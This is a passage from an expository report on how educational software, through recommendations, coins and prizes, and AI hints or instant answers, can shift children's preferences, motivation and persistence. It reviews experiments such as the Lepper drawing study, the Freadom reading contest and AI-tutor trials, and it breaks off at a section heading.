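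Many school products also don't train for long-run engagement. Math Garden matches difficulty to ability, and Freadom's formula has no term for a story's effect on later choices. Such products are therefore unlikely to develop strategies that look deliberate, like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. The side effect in Nora's example is still possible, because it requires only a lopsided display and a child whose taste follows her choices.

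### What happened to real users

Simulations can't show how easily real preferences move, because researchers choose how easily the simulated ones move. Experiments on real users can, but they are often short, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. Their results also conflict on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. In some, each person tried a wider range of things while the population converged on popular items, but in others, individuals narrowed too. The large experiments reported in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern adults and politics, so they are indirect evidence about children and schoolwork, but they do randomise what people see.

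*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the random-recommender baseline, on an Indian video and picture platform with about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform replaced the personalised feed with random posts for around 2 million of them. The analysis covers 231,814 active Hindi-language users and focuses on "toxic" posts, many of them attacks on Muslims. In the first month, users spent 35% less time on the platform. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer, but became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. People who had previously seen few toxic posts saw slightly more of them and did not share more.

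A later survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what they like even when the feed stops supplying it. This is evidence against the idea that a feed can easily change people. But these users had already spent months with the personalised feed, so it may have changed them before the experiment began. The fall in use also suggests that children given random tasks at school might do less. A comparison of their preferences would then mix the effect of what they saw with the effect of how much they saw.

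Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they built an imitation of YouTube, made its recommendations more partisan, and detected no polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is good evidence against a rapid effect but little evidence about the effects of a school year's use.

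For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). But among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on those opinions. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about the two parties.

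Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persisted because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, which they kept following after it was turned off. Some of the persistence may therefore come from the saved list of accounts more than from a change in the person. The two groups also differed from the start, since about a quarter of participants had chosen the chronological feed over the default.

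Still, the asymmetry changes how to read other null results, including Kalra's. Switching off a recommender does not restore the preferences a person would have had without it. In Nora's example, too, once L has reached 1.35, reversing the display to three projects for every puzzle isn't enough to bring her back. She would still pick a puzzle 56% of the time, so her taste would keep drifting towards puzzles, only more slowly. The program would have to show nearly four projects per puzzle before her taste began, on average, to move back towards projects. A school that wants to know whether a program changes preferences should therefore start with children who have not used it, because taking it away from regular users tests whether any change reverses.

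### A new taste or a newly discovered one

A change in the software can increase use, which can be mistaken for a change in taste. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities told people to go to bed. For a week, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

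Luo and colleagues argue that many users already liked celebrity videos before the campaign, rather than acquiring the taste from it. The recommender had rarely shown them such videos, so it had little evidence that they would watch them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and afterwards the algorithm showed them more related content. The pattern of results across users and types of content fits this account, although records of use inside an app can't rule out some real change in taste as well. The same could easily happen in a reading app. If Nora opens more animal stories after a themed week, the week may only have given the algorithm evidence of a preference her parents already knew about.

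A third possibility is that children learn what they like from the content they are given. The theoretical paper *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats people as learning their own preferences from what they consume. In its model, people learn what they like from varied experience, but learn little when the same things always come together. They learn most by trying goods one at a time. By the same reasoning, if every project Nora has done was also group work, she can't tell whether she dislikes projects or dislikes working with Oliver. A program that gave her a project to do alone might change her choices a great deal in one afternoon. That would count as drift, though many people would welcome it. In the model, whoever chooses what people experience can also use that choice to distort what they believe they like.

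These accounts lead to different predictions, which a school or developer can write down in advance. If the algorithm has learned something but Nora has not, her use of the program will change, but her choice between a puzzle and a project on the classroom table will not. If she is discovering her own taste, that choice will change, mostly during her first few tries at each kind of task. If each choice shifts her taste a little, as in the worked example, the change will continue as long as the display is lopsided, even in children who already knew both kinds of task well.

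A design used at Netflix could help to distinguish a change in children's tastes from the discovery of tastes they already had. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment to measure how recommendations affect what people watch. Users were randomly assigned to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. A school version could first let every child try several puzzles and several projects, then show more puzzles to a random half and more projects to the others for a term. At the end, all the children would choose from an equal mix. If the two halves choose similarly, the unequal displays probably haven't changed their tastes much. If they choose differently, discovery is an unlikely explanation, because both halves had tried both kinds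 of task before the displays began to differ.

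## Predict how points, prizes and payments could change motivation

Nora's fraction game gives her coins, and the coins could change how much she wants to do fractions even if the choice of tasks has no effect on her. By 1971, hundreds of studies had shown that rewards make a behaviour more frequent, and that the behaviour eventually returns to its old level when the rewards stop (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*). If rewards had no other effect, the coins would do no lasting harm. Nora might do ten items a day before the coins, thirty with them and ten again afterwards.

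The worry is that she would end up below ten. Psychologists call this the *undermining effect*. Once an expected reward for an activity has been given and then stops, a child chooses to do the activity less than she would have if she had never been rewarded. Psychologists look for the effect with a *free-choice measure*, the time a child spends on an activity when nobody requires or rewards it.

### The drawing experiment

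Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known test in 1973. They put out felt-tip pens during free play at a nursery school and watched who used them. They kept only the children who showed the most interest, about half of those observed, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* The final results cover 51 children aged three to five.

An experimenter then took each child to another room to draw for six minutes. The researchers had randomly assigned the children to three conditions. In the expected-award condition, the experimenter showed the child a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, and promised the child one for drawing. In the unexpected-award condition, the experimenter gave the child the same certificate afterwards, without having mentioned it before. In the no-award condition, the child drew without being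 promised or given a certificate.

One to two weeks later the pens were back in the classroom, with no awards on offer. The children spent these shares of their free time drawing with them:

| Condition | Share of free time |
|---|---|
| Expected award | 8.6% |
| No award | 16.7% |
| Unexpected award | 18.1% |

Children who had drawn for a promised certificate now drew about half as much as the others. The children in the unexpected-award condition had done the same drawing and received the same certificate, so neither the certificate itself nor boredom with the pens can explain the difference. Judges who did not know the conditions also rated the pictures drawn for a promised award lower, at about 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for the no-award condition.

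All of these children already liked the pens, so they had some interest to lose. The experiment didn't test how a ribbon would affect a child who had never picked up a pen. It also involved one award for six minutes' work, whereas Nora can win coins several times a minute for a whole school year.

### Two explanations

Lepper and colleagues explained the result by *self-perception*, the idea that people partly work out what they like by observing what they do. A child who draws for no reward can conclude that she likes drawing, but if she draws to get a ribbon, the ribbon also explains why she is drawing, so she attributes it less to her own interest.

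But young children don't seem to reason this way. According to Deci and colleagues, later research found that they do not discount one cause of their behaviour when another is obvious, yet rewards still reduced their interest. Lepper and others suggested in 1982 that children start from concrete experience. If Dad says a child must do something before she can go out to play, it is probably something she doesn't want to do. Over the years, she may come to expect the same of any task that adults reward.

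According to the rival explanation, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's *cognitive evaluation theory*, people enjoy an activity for its own sake when they feel that they are choosing it and are good at it. A reward can make a child feel controlled, which lowers her intrinsic motivation, or assure her that she did well, which raises it. Many rewards do both, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

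The two explanations mostly make the same predictions. Both imply that an obvious, expected reward will harm motivation, and that it will do less harm if it shows the child she is good at the task. They differ in that self-perception attributes the harm to the child having worked to get something, while under perceived control the tone of the adult giving the reward also matters.

Experiments on praise support the explanation based on perceived control. In one, some participants heard "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", while others were told only their scores and that they were well above average. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) combined five experiments of this kind. Praise that only informed people raised later free choice of the activity (d = 0.66), and praise that put pressure on them lowered it (d = −0.44). Another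 experiment found that rewards for good performance also did more harm when given in a controlling manner than in a neutral one.

A developer could test this with little effort. Suppose Nora's game gives every child the same coins but tells half of them "You should keep going to earn more" and the other half "You answered faster than last week". If self-perception is the whole explanation, both halves should choose fractions equally often once the coins are gone, because they worked for the same coins. If perceived control matters, the children who heard that they were faster should choose fractions more often.

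Nora's coins may also give her less positive feedback about her ability than they seem to. Each coin shows that one answer was right and quick, but because the game matches difficulty to her ability, her growing total mostly shows how much she has played. Under the perceived-control account, this makes coins riskier for her motivation than a display of what she has learned.

### What 128 experiments found

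Deci and colleagues pooled 128 experiments, of which 101 used a free-choice measure and 84 asked people how interesting they found the task. They included only experiments that used at least moderately interesting tasks, measured motivation after the reward had clearly ended, and had an unrewarded comparison group. A negative d means that people who had received the reward chose the activity less than those who had not.

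| What people received the reward for | Effect on later free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 |
| Performing well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback, with no other reward | +0.33 |

Suppose children who never had coins spend an average of 10 minutes of a free half-hour on fractions, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. An effect of −0.40 standard deviations would mean that children who used to get coins spend an average of 6.8 minutes, which is 3.2 minutes less. That difference is substantial across a school, even though it is easy to miss in one child.

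The results for children are more discouraging than the averages. Deci and colleagues report that praise raised free choice among college students (d = 0.43), but in the seven studies of children the effect was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Rewards for working on a task lowered free choice among both children (d = −0.43) and college students (d = −0.21). The analysis counts trophies and good-player awards as tangible rewards, along with money and prizes, so virtual coins that buy virtual trophies probably count as tangible rewards too.

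The average effect of tangible rewards was between −0.40 and −0.53 whether researchers observed the children immediately, a few days later or at least a week later. If anything, it was strongest after at least a week. Bardach and Murayama (2025) mention another explanation in *The role of rewards in motivation*, that a task merely seems dull by contrast when its reward has just disappeared. That feeling should fade, so the lasting effect counts against this explanation, although a week is short compared with a school year.

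The largest effect in the analysis came from six studies in which rewards depended on performance and some people got less than the maximum. Their free choice was lower than that of people who had received neither a reward nor feedback (d = −0.88). But people who get a smaller reward also learn that they did badly. In three studies where the comparison group got the same negative feedback without a reward, the difference almost disappeared (d = −0.03). The feedback may therefore have caused most of the drop. If so, a leaderboard, where most children don't win, could discourage children even without prizes.

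Tangible rewards lowered free choice, a measure of what people did, by 0.34, but lowered the interest they reported by only 0.07. A school that relied on a questionnaire could easily miss the effect.

*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), a newer analysis of 142 experiments, found much the same pattern for free choice. The effects were −0.42 for rewards given for working on a task, −0.48 for finishing it and −0.24 for performing well. The analysis follows the earlier method and covers the same line of research, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. It also includes only published articles, and experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published.

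### The dispute with Cameron

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1994. They found no overall harm to free choice and advised teachers that they had no reason to resist incentive systems. But in their figures, tangible rewards that people expected lowered free choice by 0.25. Their overall average was close to zero because it also included praise, which raised free choice, and such an average depends mainly on how many studies of each kind of reward it contains.

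The two teams also treated the same experiments differently. In one, participants could win up to two dollars depending on how quickly they assembled puzzles. Cameron and Pierce classed this as a reward for finishing, while Deci and colleagues classed it as a reward for performing well. In another, Cameron and Pierce compared rewarded children with a group whose experimenter had avoided eye contact and ignored the children's attempts to talk. The ignored children later showed little interest in the task, which made the rewards look better than they would have beside a normal comparison group.

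Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, analysed dull and interesting tasks separately. When dull tasks were rewarded, people did more of them later, when they were free to choose. On interesting tasks, praise increased motivation, but rewards reduced it when they were tangible, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to performance. When rewards were closely tied to performance, motivation either rose or matched that of people who got no reward. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied to Cameron in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that her group's new analysis appeared to repeat the errors of the earlier ones.

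The two sides disagree less about dull tasks than their tone suggests. Deci and colleagues analysed 11 experiments that tested rewards on both interesting and dull tasks and measured free choice. Rewards lowered free choice by 0.68 on the interesting tasks and raised it by 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.39) on the dull ones. They conclude that rewards don't increase interest in dull tasks, but their interval is also consistent with the gain that Cameron and colleagues found. Harm is also hard to detect on a dull task, because free choice can't fall if a child would never have chosen the task anyway.

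The remaining dispute is mostly about how rewards for doing well at an interesting task affect motivation. Both sides accept that when people expect a prize just for taking part in an enjoyable activity, they tend to choose it less often later, when they are free to decide. They also accept that a surprise reward does not have this effect, and that rewards do little harm to interest in dull tasks. Both sides agree that praise helps on average, although Deci and colleagues found no reliable benefit for children.

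What the two camps agree on is more useful to a school than what they dispute. A prize for minutes of use is tangible, promised beforehand and almost unrelated to performance. If a teacher offers one to a child who already likes the software, both camps would expect the child to choose the software less often afterwards. Some of the weekly usage targets that companies give teachers encourage this kind of prize.

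### Rewards as a way in

Bardach and Murayama argue that the same reward can help a child at one stage and get in her way at another, so asking whether rewards are good or bad is the wrong question. A child who knows nothing about a subject has little to be curious about, but a sticker may get her to start. As she learns, she has new questions, sees why the subject matters and finds the next part easier to understand, which gives her reasons to continue without stickers. Once she has such reasons, a conspicuous reward may distract her from them. The practical advice is to keep rewards until interest develops and then stop them.

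Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for this change from working for rewards to working out of interest, but they cite some encouraging results. For example, Clay and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding people for mental effort made them more willing to take on demanding tasks when no further reward was available. If this works in children, it matters a great deal what the software rewards, because coins for trying a hard problem might strengthen persistence, while coins for easy problems would teach children to look for easy problems.

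An invented example shows how the theory could reconcile the conflicting results. In a free half-hour, Nora spends 10 minutes on fractions and her classmate Oliver spends 1. Suppose that a term of earning coins reduces a child's existing interest by 30%, but adds 3 minutes for a child who discovers that fractions can be fun. Nora already knew that, so her time drops to 7 minutes. Oliver discovers it, and his time rises to 3.7. Their average falls only from 5.5 minutes to 5.35, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that coins make no difference.

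Adaptive software could follow the advice and phase out each child's coins as her interest grows, but a team trying to raise engagement has little reason to build this. In a two-week product test, the version that keeps coins will probably produce more engagement than the one that withdraws them, even if withdrawing them would leave children keener a year later.

### Points and badges in the classroom

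Reviews of *gamification*, which adds game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards to schoolwork, seem at first to contradict the laboratory results. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) combined 31 studies and found an average gain in motivation of g = 0.65 (g is d corrected for small samples). The gain was smaller in primary schools, at 0.31 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.58). Intrinsic motivation rose by 0.64, almost as much as the desire for outside rewards. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

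But undermining appears only after the rewards stop, and the published summary of these results does not separate pupils who were still earning points from those who no longer were. We therefore cannot tell from it whether children who enjoy maths more while collecting badges still enjoy it more than before once the badges are gone.

*Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education* (Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The review found a gain of 0.38 in 11 studies that compared gamified with ordinary teaching. It used only scores from after the teaching because many studies lacked comparable scores from before it, so some of the gain could reflect initial differences. Scores taken at the end of a gamified course also can't show what students would choose to do later without the points. The review excludes primary schools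 because younger children's motivation works differently.

There is even less evidence on real prizes. *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assessed 691 full-text studies and found only two that compared gamified classes with and without tangible rewards. It examined grades and test scores, which could rise while interest falls.

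At least one analysis has examined what happens when rewards are removed. Bardach and Murayama report that Bitter and colleagues (2022) combined two studies and found that removing pay lowered intrinsic motivation, while removing points and feedback did not. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, so points like Nora's coins may do less harm than pay, or the studies may have been too small to tell. Most gamified products also combine points with stories, characters and teamwork, so a study of the whole product can't isolate the effect of points.

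### The Freadom reading contest

The most relevant field experiment used Freadom, the Indian reading app, and its result was the opposite of what a simple undermining theory predicts. In *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 138 schools with about 9,300 pupils in grades 1 to 6 to two groups. In 75 of the schools, pupils entered a reading contest with a leaderboard that ranked them by the number of stories they finished. The top 1,000, roughly one in five of the just under 4,900 pupils in these schools, would each win six books. Pupils in the other 63 schools had the app's usual, less prominent leaderboard and no prizes.

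The contest ended on 31 May 2022, and the researchers kept counting:

| Stories finished per pupil | Contest schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| During the contest | 3.08 | 2.12 |
| In the 12 weeks after it | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the 12 weeks after the contest, pupils who had competed for books read about 75% more stories than the others. The difference was 0.30 stories, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.57. The true effect could therefore be close to zero, but a sizeable fall is very unlikely. The pupils were new to the app and all saw the same ranked list of stories, so better recommendations can't explain the difference.

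The contest offered a tangible prize, announced beforehand, for outperforming others, and most pupils won nothing. Rewards should be more likely to harm motivation under these conditions. Over the four weeks after the contest, engagement, scored as in Freadom's recommendation rule, rose by 0.44 among pupils who had been heavier users beforehand and by 0.12 among the rest. If prizes damage existing interest, the heavier users should have suffered the most, because they were already reading the most.

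Agrawal and colleagues see this as a sign that the contest strengthened the children's own motivation to read, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence of that. Even in the contest schools, the average pupil finished less than one story in 12 weeks, and only about 20% were still active at the end, compared with 19% in the other schools. That one-point difference is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers randomised whole schools but calculated the uncertainty as if they had randomised individual pupils.

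Reminders could also have produced part of the effect. During the contest, pupils received notifications in the app and their parents received WhatsApp messages, which may have made families more aware of Freadom. The rewards also had not disappeared completely. In the 12 weeks after the contest, pupils from the contest schools opened the leaderboard page 0.46 times on average, compared with 0.18 in the other schools, so some may still have been reading for rank.

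A child can also keep using an app without liking reading any more than before. She may be in the habit of opening it after dinner, or her mother may remind her. To find out whether she likes reading more, somebody would have to see whether she picks up a book when she could play with a football instead. The pupils finished more stories above their grade level, which suggests they weren't only seeking easy points, but the share of hard stories in their reading didn't clearly rise.

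The contest is still good evidence against the claim that prizes always drive children away from an activity, but it differs from the drawing experiment in ways that may matter. Lepper and colleagues chose children who already loved the pens, while many of the Freadom pupils had read only a story or two in a language they were still learning. These pupils had less existing interest for a prize to reduce, and more to discover about reading. The contest also gave books as prizes, so a child who won six of them had new reasons to read.

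### Alpha School

Alpha School, a group of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, relies on rewards more heavily than either experiment. Pupils study academic subjects on adaptive software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides encourage them but do little conventional teaching. Pupils can earn a school currency by meeting their goals, and finishing the lessons frees the afternoon for workshops and projects. The group opened campuses in several other states in 2025 and planned more for 2026.

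Its co-founder MacKenzie Price argues that motivation is the larger part of the problem, since the right lesson is no use to a child who won't do it. The Stanford reading trials lend her some support, because children left alone with a tutor used it for a few minutes a week. A parent who reviewed the model for the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 also considered the incentives essential. At the sister school that the reviewer's children attended, pupils earned a currency worth about ten cents a unit, but only for lessons in which they got at least 80% right. Cameron and colleagues would consider tying payment to performance in this way much safer than paying for minutes spent.

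In October 2025, *Wired* reported that other families had left the campus in Brownsville, Texas, and that some of them described children in distress over the software's targets. Pennsylvania's education department rejected a related online charter school in 2025, calling its teaching model untested.

The free afternoon may deserve more attention than the money. On Lepper's account, a child who has to finish maths before she can do what she enjoys could come to see maths as the unpleasant part of the day. But a child who already finds maths unpleasant has little interest to lose, and she may mind it less if it is over by lunch.

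Alpha's published test results can't show how rewards affect its pupils' motivation. The school says that its pupils score near the top nationally and learn about twice as fast as their peers. Its families chose the model, and many pay $40,000 a year or more for it, so the pupils might have done well elsewhere. More importantly, they take the tests while the rewards are in place. A child who has come to love maths could score high, but so could one who will drop it as soon as the payments stop. The school could learn more by withdrawing its currency for one subject on some randomly chosen campuses, then seeing what pupils there choose to do with a free hour.

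### Predictions to write down in advance

The table shows the expected direction of change, compared with similar children who never had the reward. "Interest" means how much a child liked the activity before the reward began. The predictions for dull tasks and for free time are the least certain.

| Reward | Interest | While it lasts | After it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins or prizes promised for minutes or for taking part | High | More use | Less free choice of the activity |
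| Coins or prizes promised for minutes or for taking part | Low | More use | No fall, possibly a rise |
| Coins or pay promised for finishing lessons | High | More completion | Probably a fall, though Cameron and colleagues dispute it |
| Pay promised for a set standard that the child reaches | High | More effort | Disputed: a small fall, no change or a rise |
| Prizes for rank, when the child does not win | High | More use at first | A fall in the laboratory, but a rise in app use across the Freadom schools |
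| Book prizes in an unfamiliar reading app | Low or mixed | More reading | More reading in the app; effect on liking to read unknown |
| Free time for finishing lessons | High | Faster completion | Probably a fall |
| Free time for finishing lessons | Low | Faster completion | Unknown |
| A surprise reward | High | No change, because the child does not expect it | No change |
| Feedback on what the child did well | High | Little change or a rise | Little change or a small rise |
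| Praise that presses the child to continue | High | Possibly more use | A fall |

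## Predict how hints and instant answers could change persistence

Nora is stuck on 1/4 + 2/3. She can keep trying, press the hint button or give up, and how the software offers help affects which she chooses. It may also affect what she does the next time she is stuck, when there may be no hint button.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, propose two ways instant help could make people give up sooner. First, it could change their expectations. If help usually finishes a problem in seconds, that starts to seem normal, and five minutes of unaided work feels harder than it used to. The help is then more tempting next time, which strengthens the expectation. Second, people could get less practice at working through being stuck. A child who never works her way out of a hard problem doesn't find out that she can, so she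 has less reason to try.

An invented example shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose that each minute Nora spends on a hard problem gives her a 20% chance of seeing how to do it. Her chance of solving it alone within m minutes is

1 − 0.8^m

If help appears after five minutes, she solves 67% of such problems herself. If it appears after one minute and she takes it, she solves only 20% herself and might conclude she is bad at hard fractions, although her ability is the same in both cases. A team that aims to maximize completion would probably prefer the one-minute version, because she gets through more problems.

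Help could also keep children from giving up. Children are more likely to stop practising after several errors in a row, and some are much more sensitive to this than others. A hint at ninety seconds might keep Nora working for five minutes when she would otherwise have quit after two.

### Three experiments that took the help away

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each experiment ended with a *removal phase*, in which the researchers withdrew the help and measured what people did without it.

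In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everybody then did the last three problems without the assistant. Participants could skip any problem. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers counted a skip as giving up.

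The other two experiments had the same design, one with fractions again and one with practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows the results after the assistant was gone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems skipped: AI group / control group | Effect on skipping, d (95% confidence interval) | Problems solved: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
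| First, fractions | 305 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) | 57% / 74% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) | 71% / 77% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) | 76% / 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is about one extra skipped problem for every four people. But the researchers point out a flaw in the comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure the rest could do basic fractions, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying. They excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

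The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the help began, and exclusions were nearly equal, at 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the assistant. With these changes, the gap in skipping shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This experiment was the largest of the three and the better of the two that used fractions, so it should count for more than the first.

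Liu and colleagues suspect that the effect differed between users. At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and these people skipped 13% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, and the control group skipped 7%. This fits the idea that ready-made answers, rather than hints, reduce persistence, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask for answers may be quicker to give up anyway. The groups had done about equally well on the problems before the help began, but those problems were easy and almost nobody skipped them, so they could hardly have shown who would give up on a hard one.

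The reading experiment found the largest effect, but that result is based on very few skipped problems. The percentages imply that the AI group skipped roughly 20 of its 255 final problems and the control group skipped two or three of its 249. When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group as a check, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, still clearly above the control group's.

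All the participants were adults, the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came right after the assistant was removed. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about children, a school year of use, or whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants also received a fixed payment, so they could skip problems and get the same money sooner, whereas Nora would have a teacher in the room.

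### Giving up or not knowing how

Liu and colleagues seem to go too far in treating skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. The AI group also solved fewer of the final problems, perhaps because copying answers had given them less practice. Someone who has practised less has to work harder on a problem and is less likely to get it right, so she might skip it even if she is as willing to struggle as before.

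The instructions could also have contributed. In the second and third experiments, the researchers encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to take their time over the problems. That advice alone might have reduced skipping in the control group.

A better test would end with a hard puzzle that fraction practice doesn't help with. If the people who had the assistant also gave up sooner on the puzzle, poorer fraction skills couldn't explain it. If they gave up sooner only on fractions, the teaching would be the first thing to fix.

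### Lower exam scores in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with a similar design, but it measured only performance. Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school took part. In four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, as an ordinary chatbot, and others had a tutor with guardrails, built on the same model.

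The guarded tutor had instructions to ask a pupil what she had done so far and where she was stuck, and to give no help until she answered. It was supposed to start with as little information as possible, add more if she still struggled, and never give the full solution.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

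The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. With the guarded tutor, practice scores more than doubled and exam scores were almost the same as with books. The message pupils most often sent to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?", and its reply was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues found no sign that pupils did any worse on an exam problem when the chatbot's reasoning on the matching practice problem was faulty, which suggests that many pupils copied the answers without following the reasoning.

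These results measure learning. A pupil who left an exam question blank after ten seconds got the same mark as one who worked on it for ten minutes and got it wrong, so the children may have learned less but persisted just as long. The researchers could have learned something about persistence by counting blank answers, although a pupil may also leave a blank because she ran out of time.

Encouragingly, the chat records show that over the four sessions, pupils with the guarded tutor increasingly offered their own attempts and asked for help with them. But they did this while using a tutor that pressed them to. The trial also can't show that withholding answers was what protected exam scores, because the guarded tutor had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the ordinary chatbot lacked.

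### Software that got pupils to try again

The largest experiment on the subject found that software can increase persistence. *Will They Try Again?* (Asher, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, run with Siyavula, a South African non-profit whose online program gives practice in maths and science. The trial covered 164,532 pupils in grades 8 to 12 and 17 million practice problems. After a wrong answer, pupils could try a similar exercise or move on. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw a short message encouraging them to try again, another saw the "Try an exercise like this again" button turn bright orange, a third got both and a fourth got neither.

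Carnegie Mellon University's *Design Tweaks That Keep Students Learning* reports that the message increased retrying by 2%, the orange button by 9% and the two together by 11%. The university's wording suggests that these are relative increases. If so, a pupil who would otherwise retry after 50 of every 100 mistakes would retry after 51 with the message, 54 or 55 with the button, and 55 or 56 with both. The effect on one child is small, but the design changes cost almost nothing and apply to millions of mistakes.

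For drift, it matters more whether the gain carries over to problems where the support doesn't appear. The button had a much larger immediate effect, but Asher and colleagues report that the message had proportionally more influence on those problems. They infer that the message's effect was "somewhat less dependent on its continued presence". That would make sense, because a pupil can remember a reason to try again after the message is gone, whereas the orange button has to be visible to work.

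The message's effect could carry over proportionally far more than the button's and still produce practically the same increase on unsupported problems. If half of the message's 2% carried over, and a tenth of the button's 9%, the increases on those problems would be 1% and 0.9%.

Even those problems were inside Siyavula, so the result doesn't show that pupils respond differently to failure elsewhere. Pressing the button also commits a pupil to only one more short exercise, which is far easier than persisting with an essay for an hour.

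The trial doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' findings. Their participants also skipped fewer problems than the control group while they had the assistant, and skipped more only after it was removed. A company that measured persistence only with the help switched on would have recorded an improvement in both cases. Siyavula's pupils may well have kept some of their gain, since the message and the button gave them more practice at dealing with failure, while the assistant gave its users less. To find out, the researchers could remove the message and the button for a random half of the pupils after a term, then compare how the two halves respond to mistakes when working on paper.

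### Fewer attempts, more work

A fall in retries can mean that the help is working. In a study of more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*) randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor inside a maths program, while the others used the same program without it. The tutor avoided giving direct answers and guided pupils through a solution after some mistakes. In the first exercise, pupils with the tutor completed about one fewer question and spent 1.64 minutes longer on each. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next question right and needed fewer attempts to get back to a correct answer. They were therefore less persistent if measured by attempts but more persistent if measured by time per question, although some of that time went on steps the tutor made them take.

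Half of the pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This rule added 4.62 questions to the first exercise, but because the extra work was required, it is weak evidence of how long the pupils would have chosen to continue. A week later, pupils under this rule who had the tutor did about three percentage points better on a question about the first exercise than those without it, though the difference might be due to chance.

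*From Dialogue to Task* (Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among university students. When students on a practice platform talked to an AI after a wrong answer, they made fewer further attempts, but those who continued were more likely to get the next one right. Nobody assigned the students to use the AI, and those who continued may have been stronger students, so the AI's help may not have caused either difference.

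More persistence isn't always better. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues note in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* that it can turn into "wheel spinning", in which a student keeps struggling without progress. If Nora adds the numerators and the denominators for the ninth time and gets 3/7, she needs help more than encouragement.

### What to look for in a product's help

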